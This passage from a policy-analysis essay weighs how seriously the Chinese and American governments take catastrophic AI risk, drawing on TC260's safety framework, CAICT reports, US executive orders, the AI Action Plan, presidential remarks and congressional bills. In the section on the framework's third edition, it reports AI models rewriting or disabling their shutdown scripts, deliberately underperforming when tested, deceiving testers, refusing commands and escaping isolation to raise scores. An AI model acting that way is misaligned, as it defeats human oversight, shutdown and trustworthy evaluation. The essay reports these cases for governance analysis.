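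The subject also seems to have reached lower-level officials. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, the sceptic about Chinese safety language who is now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that Party cadres were studying foreign theories of AI's "catastrophic risks". Study material for cadres isn't meant to reassure foreigners, so it is useful evidence that the Party wants its own people to know about the danger, though it doesn't show that the Party has accepted the theories.

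### Loss of control in three editions of the Framework

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The first edition said nobody could rule out a future in which AI obtains outside resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. None of the leaders' speeches describes such a mechanism. But TC260 gave this risk little prominence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the first edition sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use and "derivative" ones, meaning indirect effects on society. Self-aware AI beyond human control was an extreme case in the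 derivative group, which also covered job losses, data centres' electricity use and students losing their creativity by relying on AI.

The second edition, published on 15 September 2025, made the scenario more precise. TC260 now warned of a sudden "leap" in intelligence, larger than anyone expected, after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. This version is more worrying because a sudden leap might leave regulators no time to adjust their rules, as they could if progress were gradual. TC260 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", so loss of control was no longer only an item in a list of risks.

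The CAC published commentaries on its website explaining the principle. One said it was meant to guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance and wrote that the Framework protects "the long-term survival of humanity". A researcher's commentary is not policy, but the CAC chooses what it publishes, and it chose to explain its guidance to Chinese readers in terms of human survival.

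The second edition is also more practical. Geopolitechs compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than thirty measures for different stages of an AI system's life, including kill switches and ways to restore an earlier version of a model. These measures would help against runaway AI, but most would be equally useful against ordinary faults, so they are weak evidence about which danger the drafters had in mind.

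TC260 released the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, about ten days before Xi met President Trump in Washington. TC260 has launched every edition during the annual Cybersecurity Week, so the date doesn't need a diplomatic explanation. The preface introduces a newer danger than self-replication. TC260 says that models have begun to learn and improve themselves in a "self-accelerating" way, and that people should watch closely whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. American researchers call this recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones.

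TC260 added two points to the statement of principles. The first is that China should take prompt action against risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development", though the commentary on the second edition had already used the phrase about survival. The second is a commitment to "actively study consensus guidelines for responding to catastrophic AI risks". This is a small commitment, but it is the clearest statement in the principles that catastrophic risk needs its own rules.

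The most informative change is to TC260's list of technical risks inherent in models, which now includes systems that break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources without authorization, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities and refuse users' commands. A boxed passage gives cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested, then did badly on purpose or hid what they had done. In another case, a model exploited flaws in its test environment to raise its score, broke out of isolation and entered real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests.

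In 2024 the committee was worried about what a future AI might do, and by 2026 it was describing what existing models had done. Its examples closely resemble incidents involving American models, but the boxed passage names no company or country, so the committee probably didn't include them to embarrass the United States. TC260 is willing to criticize the United States elsewhere in the document, where it lists export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk in AI supply chains.

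The third edition repeats Xi's July speech word for word in the first sentences of its preface and in the sentence about keeping AI "always under human control". Those sentences add no evidence beyond the speech itself. The passages on self-acceleration, deception and catastrophic-risk guidelines are not in the speech, so the drafters must have had their own reasons to include them.

The announcement of the third edition was much blander than the text. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that the CAC guided the work, lists the institutions that took part and promises updated risk categories. It does not mention loss of control or catastrophe. Because the notice is short, the omission is weak evidence of how worried the authorities are, but it suggests that they didn't want to make catastrophe the headline for the Chinese public.

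### How the Framework grades risks and handles agents

The second edition introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. The third edition keeps these three criteria. Only the intelligence criterion is about capability, so a very powerful model in a laboratory could be graded differently from a weaker one that runs a railway. American developers' safety policies typically start from what the model can do, such as whether it can help make a weapon.

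According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the third edition keeps five levels and leaves individual industries to work out detailed rules. A separate appendix covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human should approve high-risk operations. When an organization retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The commentary compares this with managing employees, from hiring and delegating powers to signing off decisions and dismissal.

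These are practical controls against the behaviour in TC260's boxed examples. An agent with few permissions can do less damage if it stops following instructions, and removing leftover processes makes it harder for an agent to keep running after people think they have switched it off. But a company would want the same controls to stop an agent from accidentally deleting customer records. The appendix shows that the drafters take agents seriously, but it is only moderate evidence that they expect a catastrophe. The CAC and two other agencies had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk in their May 2026 policy on agents, and work on a mandatory national standard has begun.

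The same commentary points out that the third edition also covers much else, including threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and obstacles to carbon neutrality. Another appendix makes respect for national sovereignty one of the criteria for trustworthy AI. According to OhmyNews, the edition includes all the disaster risks that Americans discuss, and differs from American documents by adding these other concerns. A long list can make each item on it less important. But TC260 also put loss of control in the principles and gave it its own boxed passage, which suggests that it wasn't included only to fill out the list.

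Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use the non-binding Framework as a standard for assessing companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That could give it more force than its legal status suggests. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the Framework's third edition places no mandatory duties on developers based on how capable their models are, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported.

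### What points the other way

The third edition of TC260's Framework describes innovation in AI as the "first priority" (第一要务), but the same sentence makes preventing and defusing risk the "starting point" and the goal of governance, and calls for equal emphasis on development and safety. The wording comes from the 2024 edition, so it doesn't show that officials became less worried in 2026. The Framework expresses more alarm about AI than any other official Chinese document, yet it never proposes slowing AI down in general. Beijing gave a similar answer in September to American calls for a slower pace.

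CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology in a report released on 24 November 2025. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CAICT gave high priority to risks that already occur in current systems and could do serious harm. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in some industries, which are likely but less severe. It rated the severity of self-aware AGI and loss of control "very high", but gave them medium-to-low priority because it thought their near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology were low. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

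CAICT's ranking is the best Chinese evidence against strong concern, because CAICT had to place some risks below others, whereas a speech can call every risk important. But the ranking is mostly a judgement about timing. An official who agreed with it would accept that loss of control could be disastrous but would spend this year's money on something else. Monitoring and preparation would only just meet the threshold of worry set earlier, which requires the risk to affect what the government does.

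The ranking also dates from November 2025, before the 2026 test escapes that TC260 describes. If CAICT gave loss of control a low priority because it seemed unlikely, those cases would be a reason to reconsider, although CAICT may not have done so. The report also doesn't suggest very deep thought about the subject. Its example of AI developing self-awareness was agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which machines can do without being aware of anything.

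Concordia AI's account of the ranking is more credible than its reading of Chen's slogan, because the ranking is presumably not what the organization would like to find. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translated the report's main points in *ChinAI #343*, rendered *anquan* in its title as "Safety/Security", and the contents cover both. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which appears to be the same report, describes safety as a core inside the "flywheel" of development and argues that industry can't grow well without it. Like Ding Xuexiang's brake metaphor, the preface treats safety as a condition of going faster.

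The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is a plan for adoption that outranks everything TC260 and CAICT have written. It calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A short passage on safety mentions opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination, and repeats the Politburo's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The plan does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The omission would mean little in an industrial plan with no safety passage, but this one lists the dangers the State Council wanted officials to remember and leaves out loss of control, which TC260 had described a year earlier. This is modest evidence that the State Council did not then consider loss of control a matter for the whole government.

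China presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan to foreign governments and companies at the World AI Conference a month earlier. Its safety section proposes risk assessment, different controls for different levels of risk, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and joint emergency response. It also calls for more research to make AI easier to interpret. Concordia AI found the proposals detailed but thought it was unclear how they would be implemented. All of them would be useful against a catastrophe, but the plan warns only of "misuse and abuse" and does not mention weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes control. If Beijing had been using catastrophe mainly as a talking point for foreigners, this plan would have been the obvious place to raise it. TC260 instead raised it seven weeks later, in guidance launched at a domestic event.

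TC260's more practical documents don't always reflect the alarm in the Framework. On 22 September 2025, one week after it published the principle of preventing loss of control, TC260 released guidelines on how to classify and respond to AI emergencies. AI Safety in China noted that the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks. The same newsletter judged that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law was mainly a political signal and created no new duties for developers. A worried committee would be expected to use its emergency guidelines to explain what to do if a model copied itself out of a company's servers. The omission is therefore stronger evidence of limited concern than a similar omission from a speech, though TC260 may have had no agreed procedure to recommend.

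There is a similar gap between Chinese experts and political leaders. In November 2025 a report by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, warned of AI risks to "human survival" and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the use of a model. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. But the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion. Xi's speech eight months later weakens that conclusion, but he adopted only the general warning and did not include the experts' procedures for suspending work.

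According to Reuters, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that they can govern with standards, regulation and state oversight. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The documents fit this account better than they fit a picture of Beijing as either indifferent or alarmed. TC260 expects some models to deceive their testers and proposes permissions, approvals and shutdown procedures in response. Confidence in these measures could explain why officials describe frightening scenarios calmly.

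### Weapons

Chinese officials have written less about AI that helps people make weapons. The first and second editions of the Framework warned that malicious users might get nuclear, biological or chemical weapons knowledge from AI. The highest-ranking text on the subject is the arms control white paper that the State Council's information office published on 27 November 2025. It says that the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses are "increasingly prominent".

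Concordia AI believes the white paper was the first central government policy document to highlight the combination of AI and chemical risks. The paper also discusses nuclear, biological and cyber issues, but does not mention AI-driven risks in those fields. An official who feared engineered pandemics would probably have put AI in the biological section. The drafters may have highlighted chemicals simply to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

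CAICT left weapons of mass destruction out of its November 2025 report, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed the danger in public. It did test 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for help with cyberattacks. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. China's AI regulator seems to have raised biological risks by September 2026, when Concordia AI headlined its 10 September brief "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

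## What did Washington drop and keep after January 2025?

The most specific official Chinese warnings about AI come from TC260, a committee that cannot bind anyone. In 2024 the most specific American warnings came from the president, in an executive order that some companies had to obey. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration has sent mixed messages about catastrophic AI risk since then. These are the main American texts and statements, graded for rank and specificity like the Chinese ones, with a column for who has to comply:

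| Date | Text or statement | Rank | How specific about catastrophe | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President | High: weapons, AI that evades human control | Developers and agencies, until Jan 2025 |
| Oct 2024 | National security memorandum | President | High: weapons, harmful autonomous behaviour | Agencies |
| Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President | None | Agencies |
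| Feb 2025 | Vance's Paris speech | Vice president | None | Nobody |
| June 2025 | House hearing on AI and China | Members of Congress | High: rogue AI | Nobody |
| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House | High on weapons; does not name loss of control | Agencies, if later orders follow |
| Sept 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Two senators' bill | High: defines loss of control | Nobody |
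| Dec 2025 | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Congress and president | Medium: AGI, but no disaster scenario | The Pentagon |
| Sept 2026 | Trump's "hoax" remark | President | Names an AI takeover in order to dismiss it | Nobody |
| Nov 2026 | Trump's CBS interview | President | Low: a risk that "can be managed" | Nobody |
| Nov 2026 | Bessent's New York speech | Cabinet secretary | Low: human judgment "in command" | Nobody |

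### What Biden's government had put in writing

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened in Britain. The order coined the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that is good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example describes loss of control without using that term. TC260 wrote about AI that copies itself and seeks power eleven months later.

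The order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report to the Commerce Department. Until the department chose other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps). No publicly known model had used that much computation when Biden signed, so the rule was aimed at future systems. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower figure most likely reflects a fear of engineered pathogens.

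Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The tests covered whether a model could help with biological weapons or discover software flaws, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". But a company that reported alarming results could still release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The order does very well on rank and specificity and fairly well on whether it bound anyone, but poorly on how much anyone gave up, because the government gave up little and companies gave up only information.

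In an October 2024 national security memorandum to federal agencies, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, then a new office in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The institute was to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. But the memorandum's first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, so Washington already had that goal before Trump returned.

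These documents show that the American evidence was clearly stronger at the end of 2024, which is a problem for the strong version of the symmetry argument because it assumes the evidence was roughly level. By then, an American president had named both misuse and loss of control in an order with legal force. The Chinese leadership had included AI *anquan* in a plenum decision without describing any disaster, and the detail was in voluntary guidance. For the strong version to be true, Washington's concern would have had to fall a long way after January 2025, or Beijing's to rise as much.

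### Revocation and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in a single order that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions. The Republican platform of 2024 had singled out the AI order for repeal, on the ground that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The revocation therefore probably reflected more than dislike of Biden, even though new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders in bulk. Stronger evidence is that Trump did not replace the reporting duty. He could have reissued that part in a page if he had feared what was in the reports.

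Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to find everything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that policy, and to suspend or rescind it. It also called for an action plan within 180 days. The only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not mention catastrophe, but this is only modest evidence of indifference, since the order was short and was about removing barriers. The same caution applies to the CAC's short notice about the third edition of TC260's Framework.

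Neither order revoked the October 2024 memorandum by name. The Commerce Department also kept the AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The best-known statement of the new policy is Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that big companies asking for safety regulation may want it for their own benefit. He then added that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", a qualification that people who quote the speech usually leave out.

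Vance's speech is real evidence that he was not worried about AI catastrophe. A vice president who feared an AI disaster would be unlikely to belittle safety in front of foreign leaders, even if he opposed European regulation. But his use of "safety" has to be read as carefully as Xi's use of *anquan*. By 2025 many Republicans associated "AI safety" with content moderation, racial-bias audits and EU regulation, and an official could drop the phrase while still worrying about pathogens. Three months later, Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a well-known scenario in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether the United States could pause if the danger became real, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That answer suggests he had thought about the problem and found competition with China the harder part.

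### America's AI Action Plan

The fullest statement of the administration's policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". On its first page, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction describes the country as being in a "race to achieve global dominance". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington think tank's annotation of the plan, opens with the same line. In the White House (2025) announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable."

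A politician who talks about "dominance" may still be worried about AI. In December 2024, five senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill to guard against AI that helps people make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. American politicians use "dominance" rather as Chinese officials use "development", for a goal that nobody in government will question in public, so the rest of a document matters more than its use of the word.

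On weapons, the White House's AI Action Plan says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...". *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, highlights this line first. The plan names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. Its stated reason is that American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. This is how a military planner reasons, and it makes the testing useful for competition as well as for safety.

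The plan's section on biosecurity is more demanding. It warns that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommends that every institution with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and it calls for enforcement rather than "voluntary attestation". Biden's 2023 order had started a similar screening scheme. Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that scheme, and the plan shows that his administration still wanted one. DNA screening is the safeguard from Biden's order that the Trump administration most clearly kept.

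A third passage, on interpretability, control and robustness, comes closest to addressing loss of control. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Among specialists, "AI control" means methods for stopping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Officials may have meant the term that way, but the reason given in the text is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake". That is a concern about reliability, which people can share without fearing that AI might escape human control.

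The plan never mentions loss of control. Analysts who discount the Chinese slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" because "controllable" could reflect several motives should discount "control" in the American plan for the same reason. The American passage is still somewhat better evidence of concern about losing control than the slogan, because it identifies a technical gap and assigns agencies to close it. It is weaker evidence than TC260's description of models that deceive their testers, although TC260 ranks far below the White House.

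The *2025 AI Action Plan* applies mainly to the government rather than to companies, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Bullock thought the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), the plan has more than 100 policy directives, and Trump signed three orders alongside it. One required agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral, one sped up the building of data centres, and one set up a programme to export American AI.

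The administration immediately used orders, its strongest instrument, for ideology, construction and exports. None of the three orders covered testing frontier models, biosecurity or control, and the passages on catastrophe remained recommendations. China has similarly made binding CAC rules mainly about political content and put its warnings about runaway AI in guidance. If this pattern is a reason to doubt Beijing's concern about catastrophe, it is also a reason to doubt Washington's.

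*The AI Action Plans*, an article in the national security law journal Just Security, compares the American plan with the Global AI Governance Action Plan that China published the same month. It notes that the Trump administration never used the phrase "AI safety" but described similar concerns with terms such as "novel national security risks". It finds the American plan more detailed on frontier risks because it specifies categories of risk and the agencies responsible for them, whereas the Chinese plan calls vaguely for "timely risk assessment". It also finds that both governments treat safety as secondary to growth, though they reached that position from opposite directions.

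The comparison is sound, but China wrote its global plan for foreign partners, while the American plan was mostly an instruction to American agencies. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is closer in rank and purpose to the American plan, and comparing those two is less favourable to China. Both are national plans to spread AI through the economy, published within about five weeks of each other. The American one warned of engineered pathogens and told agencies to test for them, while the Chinese one mentioned no catastrophe. The strongest evidence of Chinese concern that year is the second edition of TC260's Framework, which came a few weeks later from a much less powerful body. It was much more explicit about loss of control than anything from Trump's White House. In the summer and autumn of 2025, then, Washington showed more concern about misuse and did so in a higher-ranking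 document, while Beijing showed more concern about loss of control.

The American plan contradicts its own warnings in one area, its support for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Just Security points out that the plan praises these models without discussing their dangers. The plan leaves the choice to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". Biden's officials had studied the dangers at length and decided that restrictions were premature but that the government should keep watching. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an open model that could help someone make a pathogen would be the hardest case for the biosecurity policy.

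### The president in 2026

Trump said little in 2025 that suggested worry about AI disasters, and his own statements are the highest-level American evidence for 2026. In May 2026, while he was in Beijing to meet Xi, NPR's *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported that he and people around him had begun to talk differently about regulation after more than a year of trying to root it out. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (QOSHE, 2026), a repost of an article from The Hill. Asked which guardrails, he answered, "guardrails that we talk about all the time".

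Trump said much the same at home. In a CNBC interview on 2 July, he said "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Subramanian, *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but 'as little as possible'*, Bloomberg). "Guardrails" is as vague as "controllable". It could mean a test for help with bioweapons, a rule against deepfakes, or nothing in particular. A worried president is only slightly more likely to use the word than an unworried one. Trump's using it in May, July and November counts as roughly one piece of evidence, just as ten ministers repeating Xi's phrase count as one.

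In September Trump took the opposite position, and much more clearly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all backed calls to slow the development of the most advanced systems. On 13 September, at a golf tournament in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. But he was not against some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026).

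That month Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that robots and AI "will not be taking over" and called the whole thing "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He suggested that people who attack AI were helping political opponents, and perhaps China. On 21 September, he was still scoffing at predictions that everyone would die and promising to speed up, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

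The hoax remark is the strongest evidence that the president was not worried about loss of control in September 2026. A worried president might well offer vague reassurance, but would be less likely to deny the danger outright. Suppose that 5 per cent of worried presidents would call it a hoax in public, to calm voters or investors, and 33 per cent of unworried ones would. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.15, which lowers a 50 per cent probability that he was worried to roughly 13 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who thinks that worried politicians often lie to prevent panic would choose a higher ratio. No senior Chinese official is on record as calling the danger a hoax, and such a remark would have been widely quoted.

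Despite the remark, the administration acted on narrower worries. In the same month, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls at the White House. Concern about hackers and pathogens is consistent with the president's view that robot uprisings are silly, and the combination fits the Action Plan fairly well.

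By November Trump was less dismissive. Douthat, who had asked Vance about a pause the year before, interviewed Trump for CBS's *60 Minutes*. The interview aired on 8 November, five days after Trump's party lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Asked about predictions of human extinction, Trump said the risk was "not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*. He said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position", and he answered "Absolutely" when asked if he would work with Democrats on AI safety legislation.

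Trump called the danger a hoax in September and exaggerated but manageable in November, which at least admits that there is something to manage. The election could also explain the change. From January 2027 he will need Democratic votes to pass any AI law, including one that suits the industry, so he would sound cooperative even if he were not worried. Reuters reported that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). The November interview is therefore weak evidence that he is worried, though it does make his September remarks a less reliable guide to what he thought two months later.

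Trump added that "China has no guardrails, by the way", except that whatever Xi says goes. That is wrong, because the CAC's registration and security assessments are guardrails, though they mainly cover content. The CAC's warnings about models that break out of tests were also more specific than anything Trump said that autumn. His remark is quite good evidence of how an American president justifies moving fast, though it is poor evidence about China.

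He also told Douthat that officials had once warned an executive at "one of the big ones" to prepare for jail over something bad involving AI, and that the executive "totally changed everything". IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* points out that he gave no name, date, alleged offence or evidence. Until someone confirms the story, it can't be used to judge the government's concern about catastrophe, and the misconduct could have been espionage or fraud.

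### Bessent's speech

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the relationship with Beijing, addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, he previewed a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI in general. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also confirmed the direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

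Bessent's phrase is hard to distinguish from Xi's "always under human control". Both men were speaking largely to a foreign audience or to people who deal with one. Neither explained how humans might lose control, and neither gave anything up by making the statement. By the consistency rule, the two phrases deserve about the same small weight. Xi's speech is somewhat stronger overall because he outranks Bessent and went on to mention measures against loss of control. Bessent's is a little more practical because testing before release is a concrete action.

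Bessent spoke from prepared remarks two days after Trump's interview aired. He treated pre-release testing as ordinary prudence, while Trump was saying that the risk was overstated. A Chinese minister would not differ from the country's leader so openly. An American cabinet secretary's prepared speech is probably a better guide than the president's interviews to what the departments are doing, but a worse guide to what the president would defend if a safeguard became expensive.

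Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week. On *Transcript*, The New Republic's opinion podcast, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders said on 23 November that he had achieved nothing there "except damaging photo ops". Her complaints were mostly about Ukraine and trade, so they don't show whether the AI dialogue made progress.

### Congress

Members of Congress have been more explicit about loss of control than anyone in Trump's administration. On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", according to the hearing transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He said that China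 was pushing to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us", and he called the scenario a wake-up call for Congress. He thus treated AI that escapes human control and AI that serves Beijing as one threat, and the usual response to the second is to develop AI faster.

Other members kept the two problems apart. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the strategic surprise that could follow if AI automated its own research. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about countries, including the United States, losing control of AI. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI policy closely and worries about extinction, saw progress in this but still found "way too much obsession" with beating China (*Congress Asks Better Questions*). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued in written testimony that the United States was in two races with China (Beall,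 2025). One was the familiar race for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was an unprecedented race toward superintelligence, which he said gets less attention because it is harder to grasp. Members heard this argument, but his testimony doesn't show whether they agreed.

Beall's group also publishes *Congress on Superintelligence*, a collection of statements by members of Congress that Peter Wildeford compiled in June 2026. It is useful for finding worried legislators, but an advocacy group has no reason to collect statements from members who are uninterested in the subject. Like Wasil and Durgin's study, the collection therefore cannot show how common the concern is.

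A few legislators worried about catastrophe have introduced bills. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Energy Department and bar them from deploying any system they had not submitted, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that subverts oversight or the means of shutting it down. On paper this is the most demanding American text about catastrophe, and unlike Biden's order it would make a company wait before deploying a system. But any two senators can introduce a bill, and doing so takes little effort.

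The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. The committee's job is to study developments that could lead to AGI, and to write policy on evaluating, adopting and governing systems more capable than any that exist and on reducing their risks. Because this requirement is law, it meets the highest standard of authority for an American text. But Congress passes a defence act every year, and members vote for thousands of provisions at once to keep the armed forces funded. Most of them probably never read this one. It does show that the negotiators who assembled the act took AGI seriously enough to plan for it, and the planning is as much about using such systems as about reducing their risks.

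Whether legislators' worry counts as the government's depends on what is being asked. A senator's speech is weak evidence of what the American state will do until enough colleagues agree with him. It is stronger evidence that people with a share of state power are thinking about catastrophe, because members of Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and block nominees, and nobody orders them to say it. Chinese politics produces no such evidence, and a sceptic about China could fairly point to this. Still, it cannot all be counted in America's favour. Comparing Congress's most worried members with the State Council's most cautious documents would decide the result in advance, as would comparing TC260 with Trump's telephone call.

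Congress is best judged by what it has enacted, and biosecurity is the easiest case, since the White House asked for DNA screening in 2025 and the companies want it. Yet Congress had still not made screening mandatory by the second quarter of 2026, more than two years after Biden's order. That quarter, the heads of major AI laboratories signed a letter calling on Congress to mandate screening and record-keeping during that session, according to *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that led the effort. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons.

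## Who tests advanced models, and what can each government compel?

The American government has tested more unreleased models for dangerous abilities than the Chinese government is known to have tested, but the Chinese government has far more legal power to keep a model from the public. Neither fact settles which government is more worried. The American government has thought about weapons enough to test models for weapons knowledge, but it may do nothing with the results. The Chinese government may have wanted the power to block releases in order to censor chatbots.

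### The testing bodies

| Body | Mandate | Staff and money | Access to models | Published work on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Evaluates commercial models for national security risks; writes voluntary guidance | Government staff; Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Chemistry benchmark; draft guidance on measuring "uplift" |
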